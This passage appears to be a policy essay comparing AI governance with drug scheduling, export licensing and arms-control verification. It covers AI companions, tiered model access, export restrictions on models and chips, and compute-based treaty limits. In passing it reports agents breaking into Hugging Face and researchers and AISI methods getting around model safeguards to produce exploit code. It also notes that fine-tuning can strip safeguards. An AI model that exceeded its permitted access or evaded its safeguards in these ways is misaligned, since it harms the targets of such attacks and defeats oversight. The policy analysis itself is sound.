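Scheduling assumes that the danger lies in a stable substance, that harm comes through use, dependence or diversion, and that officials can count the legitimate supply. AI companions best fit the assumption about dependence.

Some of the strongest evidence comes from the randomised trials in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), which studied 3,532 people. The researchers adjusted a model's internal calculations so that it sought a relationship with the user more or less strongly. Over four weeks, users came to enjoy the relationship-seeking versions less, yet they showed growing signs of attachment and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Researchers associate this pattern of wanting something more while liking it less with addiction. The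 month of use had no discernible benefit for psychological or social health.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text or one of two voice styles, and to have different kinds of conversation. The people who used it most each day reported more loneliness and emotional dependence, and socialised less. But participants chose how long to spend on it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

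These results justify concern, but they are weak support for treating companions as controlled drugs. Gillespie and Oliva distinguish dependence, an ordinary biological result of taking some medicines for weeks, from addiction, which means continuing to use a drug despite the harm it does. A month-long trial that measures attachment cannot show how many users would keep using a companion for years despite serious harm.

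The trial by Kirk and colleagues also suggests a better remedy. The researchers changed how attached people became by changing the model's behaviour. A developer can do the same for every user at once, an option that a heroin maker doesn't have. A law can therefore target the features that create dependence and leave the rest of the chatbot alone, as the Addictive Design Act would for minors. Bernstein's Brookings proposal for approval and recall would also let companies fix a companion and return it to the market.

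A general ban on AI companions would face some of the problems of prohibition. Many teenagers already use them, so legislators have missed the early stage at which the Quaalude ban worked. Determined users could run an open-weight companion at home, without the safeguards a company might provide. It is unclear how many would do this, because nobody has shown that people want chatbots as persistently as they want opioids.

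The pharma problem applies more easily to AI. A company that earns money from the time users spend with an AI companion has a reason to make leaving difficult. Lawrence and Pozen extend their argument to social media platforms and other habit-forming products that aren't drugs. This reasoning supports limits on what sellers do, but not punishing users or requiring teenagers to get a doctor's permission to talk to a chatbot.

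### Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Other AI systems are dangerous because of what someone could do with their capabilities. Anthropic already sets different levels of access on this basis. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos share one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

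This resembles the registration of laboratories and pharmacies, except that the manufacturer decides who qualifies. The US government had, however, restricted earlier Fable and Mythos models that summer. Drug law has also put one substance in two classes. In April 2026 the acting attorney general moved marijuana products to Schedule III if the FDA had approved them or they came from a business with a state medical licence. Other marijuana remained in Schedule I, even when it came from an identical plant.

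A regulator that had to make the three statutory findings about Mythos would probably find a high potential for abuse, since an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, had already completed one of AISI's simulated attacks. But one of the DEA's signs of abuse potential, that people take a drug on their own initiative instead of on medical advice, fits Mythos poorly. A security researcher who experiments with Mythos on their own initiative may be doing what the public needs. The DEA's concern with hazards to other people's safety fits better, because the victims of a cyberattack are usually strangers to the attacker.

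The second finding would be about accepted professional use instead of medical use. Mythos has plausible uses in finding security flaws and studying disease, but it is unclear who must accept them or on what evidence. The DEA traditionally wanted several controlled trials. In 2023 the health department proposed a looser test for marijuana, based on the experience of more than 30,000 practitioners in 38 states. A new model has neither kind of evidence on the day of its release. Regulators who followed the DEA's usual reading of the Act would have to put every new model in Schedule I until someone supplied the evidence.

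Safety under supervision is even harder to achieve with an agent. A doctor can see a patient weekly and reduce the dose, but an agent may take thousands of steps overnight. OpenAI's staff were about as expert as supervisors can be, but they didn't stop their agents from breaking into Hugging Face. Mythos could therefore have an accepted use but no accepted safety under supervision, which fits neither Schedule I nor Schedule II.

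Fable's schedule would depend on how well its safeguards hold. It might need no schedule if they are reliable, but if users can easily get around them, it has much the same potential for abuse as Mythos. AISI's automated method of defeating safeguards is a reason for caution. Drug regulators faced a similar question in 2010, when Purdue made OxyContin tablets harder to crush and inject, and the new tablets stayed in Schedule II.

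Drug scheduling assumes that supply can be counted, but counting doesn't detect the theft of model weights. If a pharmacy receives 1,000 tablets, dispenses 900 and has 80 left, an inspector knows that 20 are missing. If someone copies a model's weights, the original is still there and the count doesn't change. Production quotas would also achieve little, because the thief can make as many copies as their computers can store.

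The DEA's rule on suspicious orders is more useful, provided the model stays on its developer's servers, because the developer can then record what each approved organisation does and investigate unusual volume or a change in pattern. A cancer laboratory that starts scanning hospital networks for weaknesses would stand out. In the opioid crisis, distributors had to report the pharmacies that brought them revenue. A developer would have the same conflict of interest with its largest customers, so a regulator should also be able to examine the records itself.

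### Is a fine-tuned copy an analogue?

If someone fine-tunes an openly available model to help with cyberattacks, the copy will share nearly all of its weights with the original and easily pass a test of structural similarity. But similarity is a poor measure of how dangerous the copy is, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, and another company's model with entirely different weights may be just as good at hacking. Benzylfentanyl showed that structure is an unreliable guide to a chemical's danger, and it is probably a worse guide for AI.

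A test of similar effect makes more sense. A regulator could run the copy through the same cyber ranges as a restricted model and apply the same controls if it performed as well. The test would also cover unrelated models without the regulator having to list each one. Deciding how much testing is enough would be difficult, because a copy that fails may pass when given more computing power.

The Analogue Act also depends on intent, since it applies only to substances meant for human consumption. An AI version could likewise apply only to copies made or supplied for harmful use, which would protect a hospital that fine-tunes a model to read its own records. Without such a limit, the hospital's copy could face tighter controls than the approved model it came from, because the drug rule treats an unapproved analogue of a Schedule II drug as a Schedule I drug.

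Even a well-written analogue rule would mostly punish people after they had supplied the copy. It could deter a company that offers fine-tuning, since the company can be identified and located and has customers to lose, but it would do much less about anonymous uploads. Controls on ingredients might work earlier. The closest equivalents for AI are computing power and specialised training data, but these have far more innocent uses than ephedrine, so a purchase is weaker evidence of the buyer's intent.

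### Why drugs rarely leave Schedule I

American law makes it much easier to restrict a drug than to loosen the restriction. Vanderbilt Law's *While Marijuana Will Soon be Rescheduled* reports an explanation from Robert Mikos, a law professor there. The DEA insists that a drug with no accepted medical use must stay in Schedule I, however low its potential for abuse. Researchers traditionally needed large controlled trials to prove a medical use, but Schedule I makes those trials hard to run. In fifty years, only one Schedule I drug, the epilepsy medicine Epidiolex, has met that requirement.

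Mikos doesn't think the health department's newer test solves this. The test requires wide experience with a drug, so campaigners must first persuade many states to legalise its medical use, and patients and doctors must then risk breaking federal law. About 90 per cent of Americans support medical marijuana, but fewer than a quarter support legalising psychedelics. Mikos would have the DEA weigh abuse, dependence and medical use together, so that a drug could leave Schedule I without an accepted use if its dangers were low enough. Kreit (2026) sees more potential in the marijuana decision in *How Marijuana Rescheduling Could Transform the Controlled Substances Act*. The Act doesn't define its key terms, and the DEA has long interpreted them strictly, so a looser interpretation could matter for other drugs.

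Another obstacle, according to Gillespie and Oliva, is that scheduling a drug produces evidence for keeping it scheduled. The DEA regards diversion, and use without medical advice, as evidence of a drug's potential for abuse. But scheduling makes the drug harder to get from a doctor, which pushes people towards both. The FDA has never defined "potential for abuse", according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Word That Decides Every Drug Sentence in America* (2026), so the agencies have no fixed standard that could end this cycle.

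Marks (2025), in *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers*, blames how the two agencies have shared the work. An early version of the 1970 law gave the attorney general sole power over scheduling. After medical experts objected, Congress made the health department's scientific recommendations binding. The Justice Department now holds that these recommendations bind the DEA only until the agency publishes a proposed rule. The health department thinks they bind the DEA throughout the process, and Marks agrees. He also argues that the health department often adopts the DEA's view when it should be checking that view.

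However, a recent GAO report found that the DEA had agreed with the health department in all 84 cases that reached a final decision, according to Hasse (2026) in *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork*. This could mean that the DEA follows the scientists, or that the scientists defer to the DEA, as Marks contends. The figure also leaves out cases that never reached a decision. The GAO told the agencies to improve how they evaluate drugs, as Angell (2026) reports in *Federal Watchdog Agency Says Drug Scheduling Process Has 'Gaps'*.

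Rescheduling a drug can be slow even when two presidents support it, as with marijuana. President Biden ordered a review in October 2022, and the Justice Department proposed a move to Schedule III in May 2024. President Trump told officials to speed up the process in December 2025. The April 2026 order moved only some products, and a DEA judge paused the wider proceedings in September to consider the GAO report. Both sides filed their final briefs in early November and were waiting for the judge's decision (Angell, 2026, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*).

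### Research access and expiry dates for AI controls

In 1970 the pharmacologist Joseph Cochin warned Congress that Schedule I would put valuable research tools almost out of scientists' reach. Marks thinks such fears have largely come true. The same mistake would be especially harmful for AI, because outside researchers find many of the flaws that developers miss. If only companies with a commercial use for Mythos can obtain it, few independent people will be able to check whether its restrictions are necessary or its safeguards work. A law that restricts a model should therefore give qualified researchers a separate way to get access as soon as the restriction begins, without requiring them to prove the model useful before they can study it.

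AI restrictions would also go out of date much faster than drug schedules. Plaintiffs in a 2019 case calculated that petitions to reclassify a drug took about nine years on average. Open-weight models may match a restricted model's hacking ability within months. Once an open model can do what Mythos does, restricting Mythos would burden laboratories and security firms that follow the law, while criminals used the open model. A regulator could avoid this by comparing each restricted model with those anyone can download, and lifting the restriction once one of them is as capable.

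Expiry dates would help, because officials would have to justify keeping a restriction instead of waiting for someone to petition against it. The 1985 order on benzylfentanyl lapsed after a year, which ended control of a substance that turned out to be harmless. But the order on fentanyl's relatives also had an expiry date, and Congress had to step in repeatedly to keep some very dangerous drugs under control. An AI regulator would need the power to renew a restriction without a new statute, provided it repeats the tests and publishes the results.

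## Export controls: licensing who may receive chips, models and access

Export controls are the main way weapons law regulates trade, and they can cover access to an item as well as the item itself. In the United States, the State Department licenses exports of most weapons, while the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of civilian items with possible military uses. BIS has restricted advanced AI chips since October 2022. In June 2026 it also restricted two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic responded by shutting them down for everyone.

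### How an export licence works

Suppose a supplier in California wants to sell 1,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips to a data-centre company in Malaysia.

1. Item: The supplier checks whether BIS's rules apply to the chips. They do, and they would apply even if the chips were coming from a foreign factory that used American technology.
2. Classification: BIS gives each kind of controlled item a number. One of these, 3A090.a, covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). TPP is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 scores about 15,800.
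3. Destination: The need for a licence depends on the country. Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil joined the list on 19 November 2026 because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there.
4. Recipient: The supplier finds out who owns the buyer. A Chinese company's subsidiary needs a licence wherever it operates, as BIS confirmed in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026). A buyer with an American parent escapes the new Malaysian requirement if the supplier files reports.
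5. End use: The supplier asks what the buyer will do with the chips, such as renting them to Chinese companies.
6. Decision: BIS approves the sale, refuses it or sets conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse to license chips like the H200 for China. One condition in the Federal Register text limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number sold for use in the United States.
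7. Penalties: Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a deliberate violation can bring 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. BIS can also fine a company that broke the rules by accident, or ban it from exporting.

Under American law, an export can happen without anything leaving the country. If a chip design company in Texas shows controlled technical files to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to India, and the company needs a licence if sending the files there would require one. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents or people with refugee status.

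Export licensing is based on the assumptions that the danger of a technology depends on who possesses it and that the state can limit that danger by blocking transfers. These assumptions hold fairly well for advanced chips, because few companies can make them and each chip can be in only one place at a time. They hold much less well for things that people can copy or use remotely.

### Encryption

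In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and intelligence agencies didn't want foreigners to have encryption that the agencies couldn't break. In 1994 the State Department let anyone export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with printed encryption programs that a foreign reader could type into a computer, but required a licence to export the same programs on a floppy disk.

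Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who had written an encryption program called Snuffle, sued because the licensing rules stopped him from publishing and teaching it freely. A federal trial court agreed that his software was a form of speech (Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*). The case left no binding precedent because the government loosened its rules before the courts reached a final decision. In 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list, and from 2000 it let people post encryption source code online without a licence if they notified the government.

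Export controls on encryption show how hard it is to control something a person can write down and retype. They are a weaker guide to controlling the weights of an advanced model, because a foreign programmer can't recreate those from a textbook. Until the weights leak, keeping them in the country denies foreigners something expensive to replace.

### The weights rule that nobody enforced

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, made the weights of some advanced models a controlled item for the first time. This control applied only to models whose developers had not published the weights and whose training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations. Most of the rule concerned chips. It set up worldwide licensing and limited how many chips many countries could receive.

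Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected in *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) that the rule covered many mainstream products, including consumer products, regardless of how people used them. Days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS removed it on 19 November 2026, along with the classification for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

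The repeal is poor evidence about whether controlling weights can work, because the government never tried it and the industry complained mostly about chips. The rule would also have done little against theft, because thieves would have ignored the licensing requirement.

### Renting chips abroad

The rule that removed the control on model weights also added one on remote access to chips. Chinese companies could not legally buy the best Nvidia chips, but they could rent time on them in other countries. Megaspeed International and similar firms built data centres in Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. BIS had allowed such arrangements, deciding in 2009 and again in 2014 that its rules did not cover computing power supplied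 through the cloud.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule treats companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo the same way. The threshold is a combined TPP of more than 12 million. For a data centre that uses H200 chips, this works out as follows:

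12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 per chip ≈ 760 chips

If a Chinese company rents 500 H200s in a Malaysian data centre that has no other Chinese customers, the data centre stays below the threshold. If it rents 1,000, the supplier needs a licence under this rule as well as the general one for Malaysia. A data centre that starts serving Chinese customers after its chips arrive must get a licence then. Those already serving them above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, because BIS considers them less dangerous.

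Morrison Foerster notes that the threshold applies to one data centre or to several networked to work as one. A company could rent 700 chips in each of five unconnected data centres and apparently stay within the rule. It would struggle to train an advanced model that way, because training requires the chips to exchange data constantly, but it could easily run thousands of separate agents. The rule is therefore likely to hinder training more than the use of agents at scale.

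BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told the Wall Street Journal that this was unprecedented and showed that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government may also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them.

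China has proposed its own export controls. A draft list published on 16 October 2026 covers 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The list would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces (which let other software use a model), according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese developer would need a licence to install a restricted agent on a Brazilian bank's servers, but not to let the bank use the same agent over the internet. The draft exempts technology that is already public. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

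The Chinese draft makes sense as a way to protect valuable technology, since people who use a model through a website don't receive its weights. China's commerce ministry says preventing misuse is one of the draft's aims, but the draft is less suited to that because a criminal could use an agent to attack a bank without having the weights.

### The shutdown of Fable and Mythos

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on the security risks of the most advanced models. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for deciding which models it covered, and to set up a voluntary system for developers to give the government access 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026).

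Ten days later, BIS told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. BIS acted under the Export Control Reform Act, using an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a particular company without a new public regulation. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Spencer Fane says the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone.

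Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Spencer Fane writes that they used it to find software flaws and produce code that exploited them. Anthropic mentioned only a few minor, known flaws, and said that other public models could find them without having their safeguards bypassed. It argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so the same standard would stop nearly every new release. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

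Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls almost 20 days later. Anthropic added a filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and agreed to give the government access to future models before release. It also promised to share information about new ways around its safeguards, report malicious activity and provide computing power for joint research. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

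None of the conditions Spencer Fane lists concerns foreign users. The government used its power over exports to obtain better safeguards and early testing, which resemble drug approval more than export control. That may explain why the order fits export law poorly. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. On that view, someone in Toronto who chats with Fable has not received an export.

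In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) called the result "a licensing system in disguise". He considered it worse in some ways than FDA-style approval, which he also opposes, because nobody outside the government knew what had made Fable too dangerous or what would make it safe. He wants Congress to pass a law with clear standards and a right to appeal. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a fair and transparent process set by statute.

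On 3 August senators including Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Warner asked the administration what standards and legal powers it was using, and how a company could challenge a restriction. They warned that unpredictable controls would push customers towards Chinese open-weight models. Customers had reason to worry, since they had received no notice before Fable became unavailable. The executive order's deadline had passed on 1 August without any public sign of the promised process.

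The criticism of the procedure is persuasive. Londoño's suggestion that the government may use these powers to retaliate against companies is harder to judge, because the public evidence shows a lack of standards but not a motive. The government could reply that it had to act before it was sure, and few other legal powers could have stopped a model worldwide in one evening. But a restriction on foreign users would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach a month later, because OpenAI's own staff had started the agents involved.

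### The dispute over cryptography research

In December 2026 the US government tried to slow the spread of knowledge, rather than chips or models. After OpenAI and Anthropic told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report cited in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

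In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, the companies said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. Days before the statement, Anthropic had published four papers on a different kind of cryptography, including one that described a new attack.

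An export licence is a poor tool for controlling discoveries like these. American export rules generally don't cover published information, so BIS loses most of its power over a discovery once someone publishes it. Even if nobody does, other researchers may find the same weakness. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made this point in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), where she supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing research because nobody can assume discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

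Secrecy can still be useful for a short time. If banks and hospitals need six months to replace a weak system, keeping the weakness secret until then could prevent harm, provided they use the time and nobody else finds the weakness before they finish. AI makes rediscovery more likely, because a model that found a weakness once may find it again for another user. Safeguards on the models may therefore matter more than restrictions on who can read the findings.

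### Does the First Amendment protect model weights?

A law that stopped developers from publishing weights would face the objection that it is a prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before publication. American courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional. Bernstein made the same objection to the rules on Snuffle.

Mark and Scher think it would probably fail for weights. They compare weights to object code, the version of a program that a machine runs. In their reading, the appeal court in Bernstein's case declined to treat object code as speech. They think the First Amendment probably does protect training algorithms, because engineers write and discuss them, whereas nobody discusses a model's trillions of parameters one by one.

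This last argument is weak, because the First Amendment protects digital photographs even though nobody discusses those pixel by pixel either. Mark and Scher also acknowledge the objection that judges may not be able to separate what a language model does from what it expresses, since its function is to produce expression.

A better reply is that weights may be partly speech but can also do things, such as let anyone run an agent capable of breaking into a hospital's network. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another encryption case, a federal appeal court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it.

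Mark and Scher expect courts to be very hostile to a ban on publishing AI research, which the government could justify only by showing a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat. They think courts would more readily accept a licensing system for models because it can include procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt judicial review. A letter like the one sent to Anthropic would probably fail that test if BIS used it to stop someone from publishing weights. The Export Control Reform Act makes this problem worse by exempting BIS's decisions from the usual rules on judicial review, although companies can still bring constitutional claims.

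The government's case would also depend on which models people could already download. It would be weak if one of them were equally capable, and strongest if the weights at issue were far more dangerous than any of them.

### Agents that work across borders

Suppose a company in Dubai rents an agent from an American developer and gives it a password to a warehouse system in Poland. The agent runs on a server in Virginia, logs in to the Polish system and cancels the wrong orders. The weights and chips have stayed in Virginia, so on BIS's traditional view nothing has been exported. The November 2026 rule doesn't apply either, because the customer has no parent company in China or another embargoed country and no chips have gone abroad. China's draft would also exempt an agent that customers use through a programming interface.

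Export law applies when something is transferred, because an arms maker loses control of a missile once it has delivered it. The developer of a rented agent keeps control throughout, so a useful rule would require the developer to know its customers, keep records of what their agents do and cut off access when something goes wrong. Those duties should not depend on the customer's nationality.

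## Arms treaties: limits that rivals can check

Under an arms treaty, a government accepts limits on itself in return for similar limits on its rivals, whereas export controls restrict what other countries can obtain. Rivals rarely trust each other's word, so the most ambitious treaties include verification, which lets each party check that the others are complying.

### How nuclear safeguards work

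Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promise not to build nuclear weapons but may still run nuclear power stations. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody diverts the material to bombs. The system has five steps:

1. Define the item. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so inspectors track these and the materials from which people make them.
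2. Declare holdings. Each country tells the IAEA what material it has and where.
3. Inspect. Inspectors compare the declarations with what they find, and use cameras and seals between visits.
4. Detect a breach in time. Inspectors aim to notice missing material before anyone could turn it into a bomb.
5. Respond. The IAEA's board can report a country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. The IAEA cannot punish anyone itself, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing dual-use technologies*.

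The IAEA's "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (Moore 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). The IAEA aims to detect a loss of this size within a month if the material is ready to use in a bomb, within three months if it is still in spent reactor fuel, and within a year if it needs further enrichment. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that these periods should roughly match the time needed to turn the material into a weapon.

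The quantities partly reflect politics and money. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. Moore writes that if the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which it would struggle to afford.

Safeguards can also miss a secret programme. IAEA inspectors discovered Iran's breaches of its obligations only after an Iranian opposition group exposed the country's hidden nuclear work in 2002. The rules are loosest for the most powerful countries. China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States accept safeguards only at selected facilities, under voluntary agreements, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. A treaty on advanced AI would need to apply its strictest checks to the most powerful countries, because the leading developers are in the United States and China.

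Chemical weapons inspectors have stronger powers on paper. If one country suspects another of cheating, it can request a "challenge inspection" at 12 hours' notice, which the suspected country has no right to refuse. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors at all. The Soviet Union joined it but ran a weapons programme in secret until defectors revealed it. The United States later rejected a proposed verification system for the convention, partly to protect companies' secrets.

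### When governments accept inspectors

In *Dual Use Deception*, political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use two variables to explain why some weapons are easier to limit than others. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low. The second, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When integration is high, a close look reveals more secrets unrelated to the treaty. Low distinguishability and high integration together create what they call a "dead zone", in which governments reject almost every workable form of inspection.

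How easily rivals can tell a weapon from civilian technology can change over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their ballistic missiles, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted inspections to tell them apart, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and took off from well-known sites. Each country could now tell them apart by satellite, and the two agreed on limits without inspections on the ground. Anti-satellite weapons became harder to control over the same period, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

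Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies across 29 historical episodes, including these:

| Technology | Easy to tell military from civilian use? | Military use | Civilian use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range rockets, 1970–2020 | Yes | Narrow | Narrow | Limits with various checks |
| Nuclear, 1945–2020 | No | Narrow | Narrow | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Chemical, 1850–2020 | No | Narrow | Wide | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
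| Biological, 1953–2020 | No | Narrow | Wide | Treaty without verification |
| Cyber weapons, 1969–2020 | No | Wide | Wide | No treaty |

Chemical and biological technology have the same scores on the two variables, but only chemical technology has inspectors. The variables cannot explain that difference, so politics must account for some of it. A bad score makes verification difficult but not impossible.

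Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone because they expect that inspectors would need access to a system's inner workings to tell whether its purpose is military, and that governments would refuse. But chips, model weights and agents pose different problems.

Large clusters of chips are the easiest to find. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that they use a lot of electricity, need cooling and depend on a few suppliers. But the same cluster may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking how a country used its chips could also learn how quickly the country could mobilise computing power in a crisis. Vaynman and Volpe excluded components such as microprocessors from their study, so their results do not directly test a treaty on chips.

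Weights are much harder to control. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, so a copy fits on a portable drive. A government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to its rivals that no copies remained. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, copying the weights would take:

8 trillion bits ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 13 minutes

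The IAEA aims to detect missing plutonium within a month. An inspectorate for AI model weights would have about two hours, so it would need to detect a forbidden model while the developer was still training it.

Agents are probably the hardest to classify. An agent looking for weaknesses in a network does much the same thing whether its user wants to repair or exploit them, and companies also use agents for ordinary office work. For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments limit behaviour instead of possession. Countries could, for example, promise not to use agents to attack one another's hospitals. Inspectors would not need to see inside the agents, but nobody could respond until after an attack, and the victim would have to work out who was responsible.

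### The Alva Myrdal Centre's treaty data

In April 2026 about 60 arms-control specialists and students spent two days analysing treaty data from the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 agreements signed between 1817 and 2021 by their level of oversight. At the top level, an independent body verifies compliance. Below that, countries report on themselves or can only raise concerns with one another. Nearly 40 per cent of the agreements had no oversight. Countries signed 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

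*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores the strength of verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100, based on factors such as how deeply inspectors can look and whether inspections start automatically. START I, which reduced American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, scored highest at 58.69, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. Treaties on high-risk weapons scored on average only 13.97 points more than those on low-risk weapons. The team attributes the exceptions to this pattern mostly to political conditions at the time of the negotiations.

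*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. International inspection bodies used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors sent by one country to check another. The paper concludes that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous remote monitoring of computing, with visits as a backup.

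These counts show that rivals have often accepted intrusive inspections, and that a weapon's danger alone does not persuade them to. But the counts are weak evidence about what would work for AI. Frequent use of remote monitoring does not prove that it catches more cheating, and a camera that can count missiles leaving a factory cannot show what a chip is calculating. The scores also describe what treaties require, which may differ from what countries do. New START, a later nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, had the second-highest score, 56.84. But Russia halted inspections in 2022, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor.

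### How quickly a computing limit goes out of date

Most detailed proposals for an AI treaty would limit the computing used to train a model, because inspectors can measure it. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a version in which countries ban training above a set number of operations, move all large clusters of chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. The countries would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, because developers could use it to reach the same capability while staying under the limit.

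Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a level that the largest have probably passed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the limit must fall tenfold, to 10²⁵, to keep blocking that capability after:

log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) collects several measured rates, which vary widely. The one based on the most recent models is 3.22-fold a year, which shortens the period only slightly, to 2.0 years. But it measures the cost of running models, and a treaty would limit training. The computing needed for the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023.

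Developers have since made large gains in later stages of training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) accounts for these gains and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of twofold to fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher estimate.

| Basis for the rate | Yearly fall in computing needed | Time until the limit must fall tenfold |
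|---|---|---|
| First stage of training, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 2.3 years |
| Assumption in the example | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
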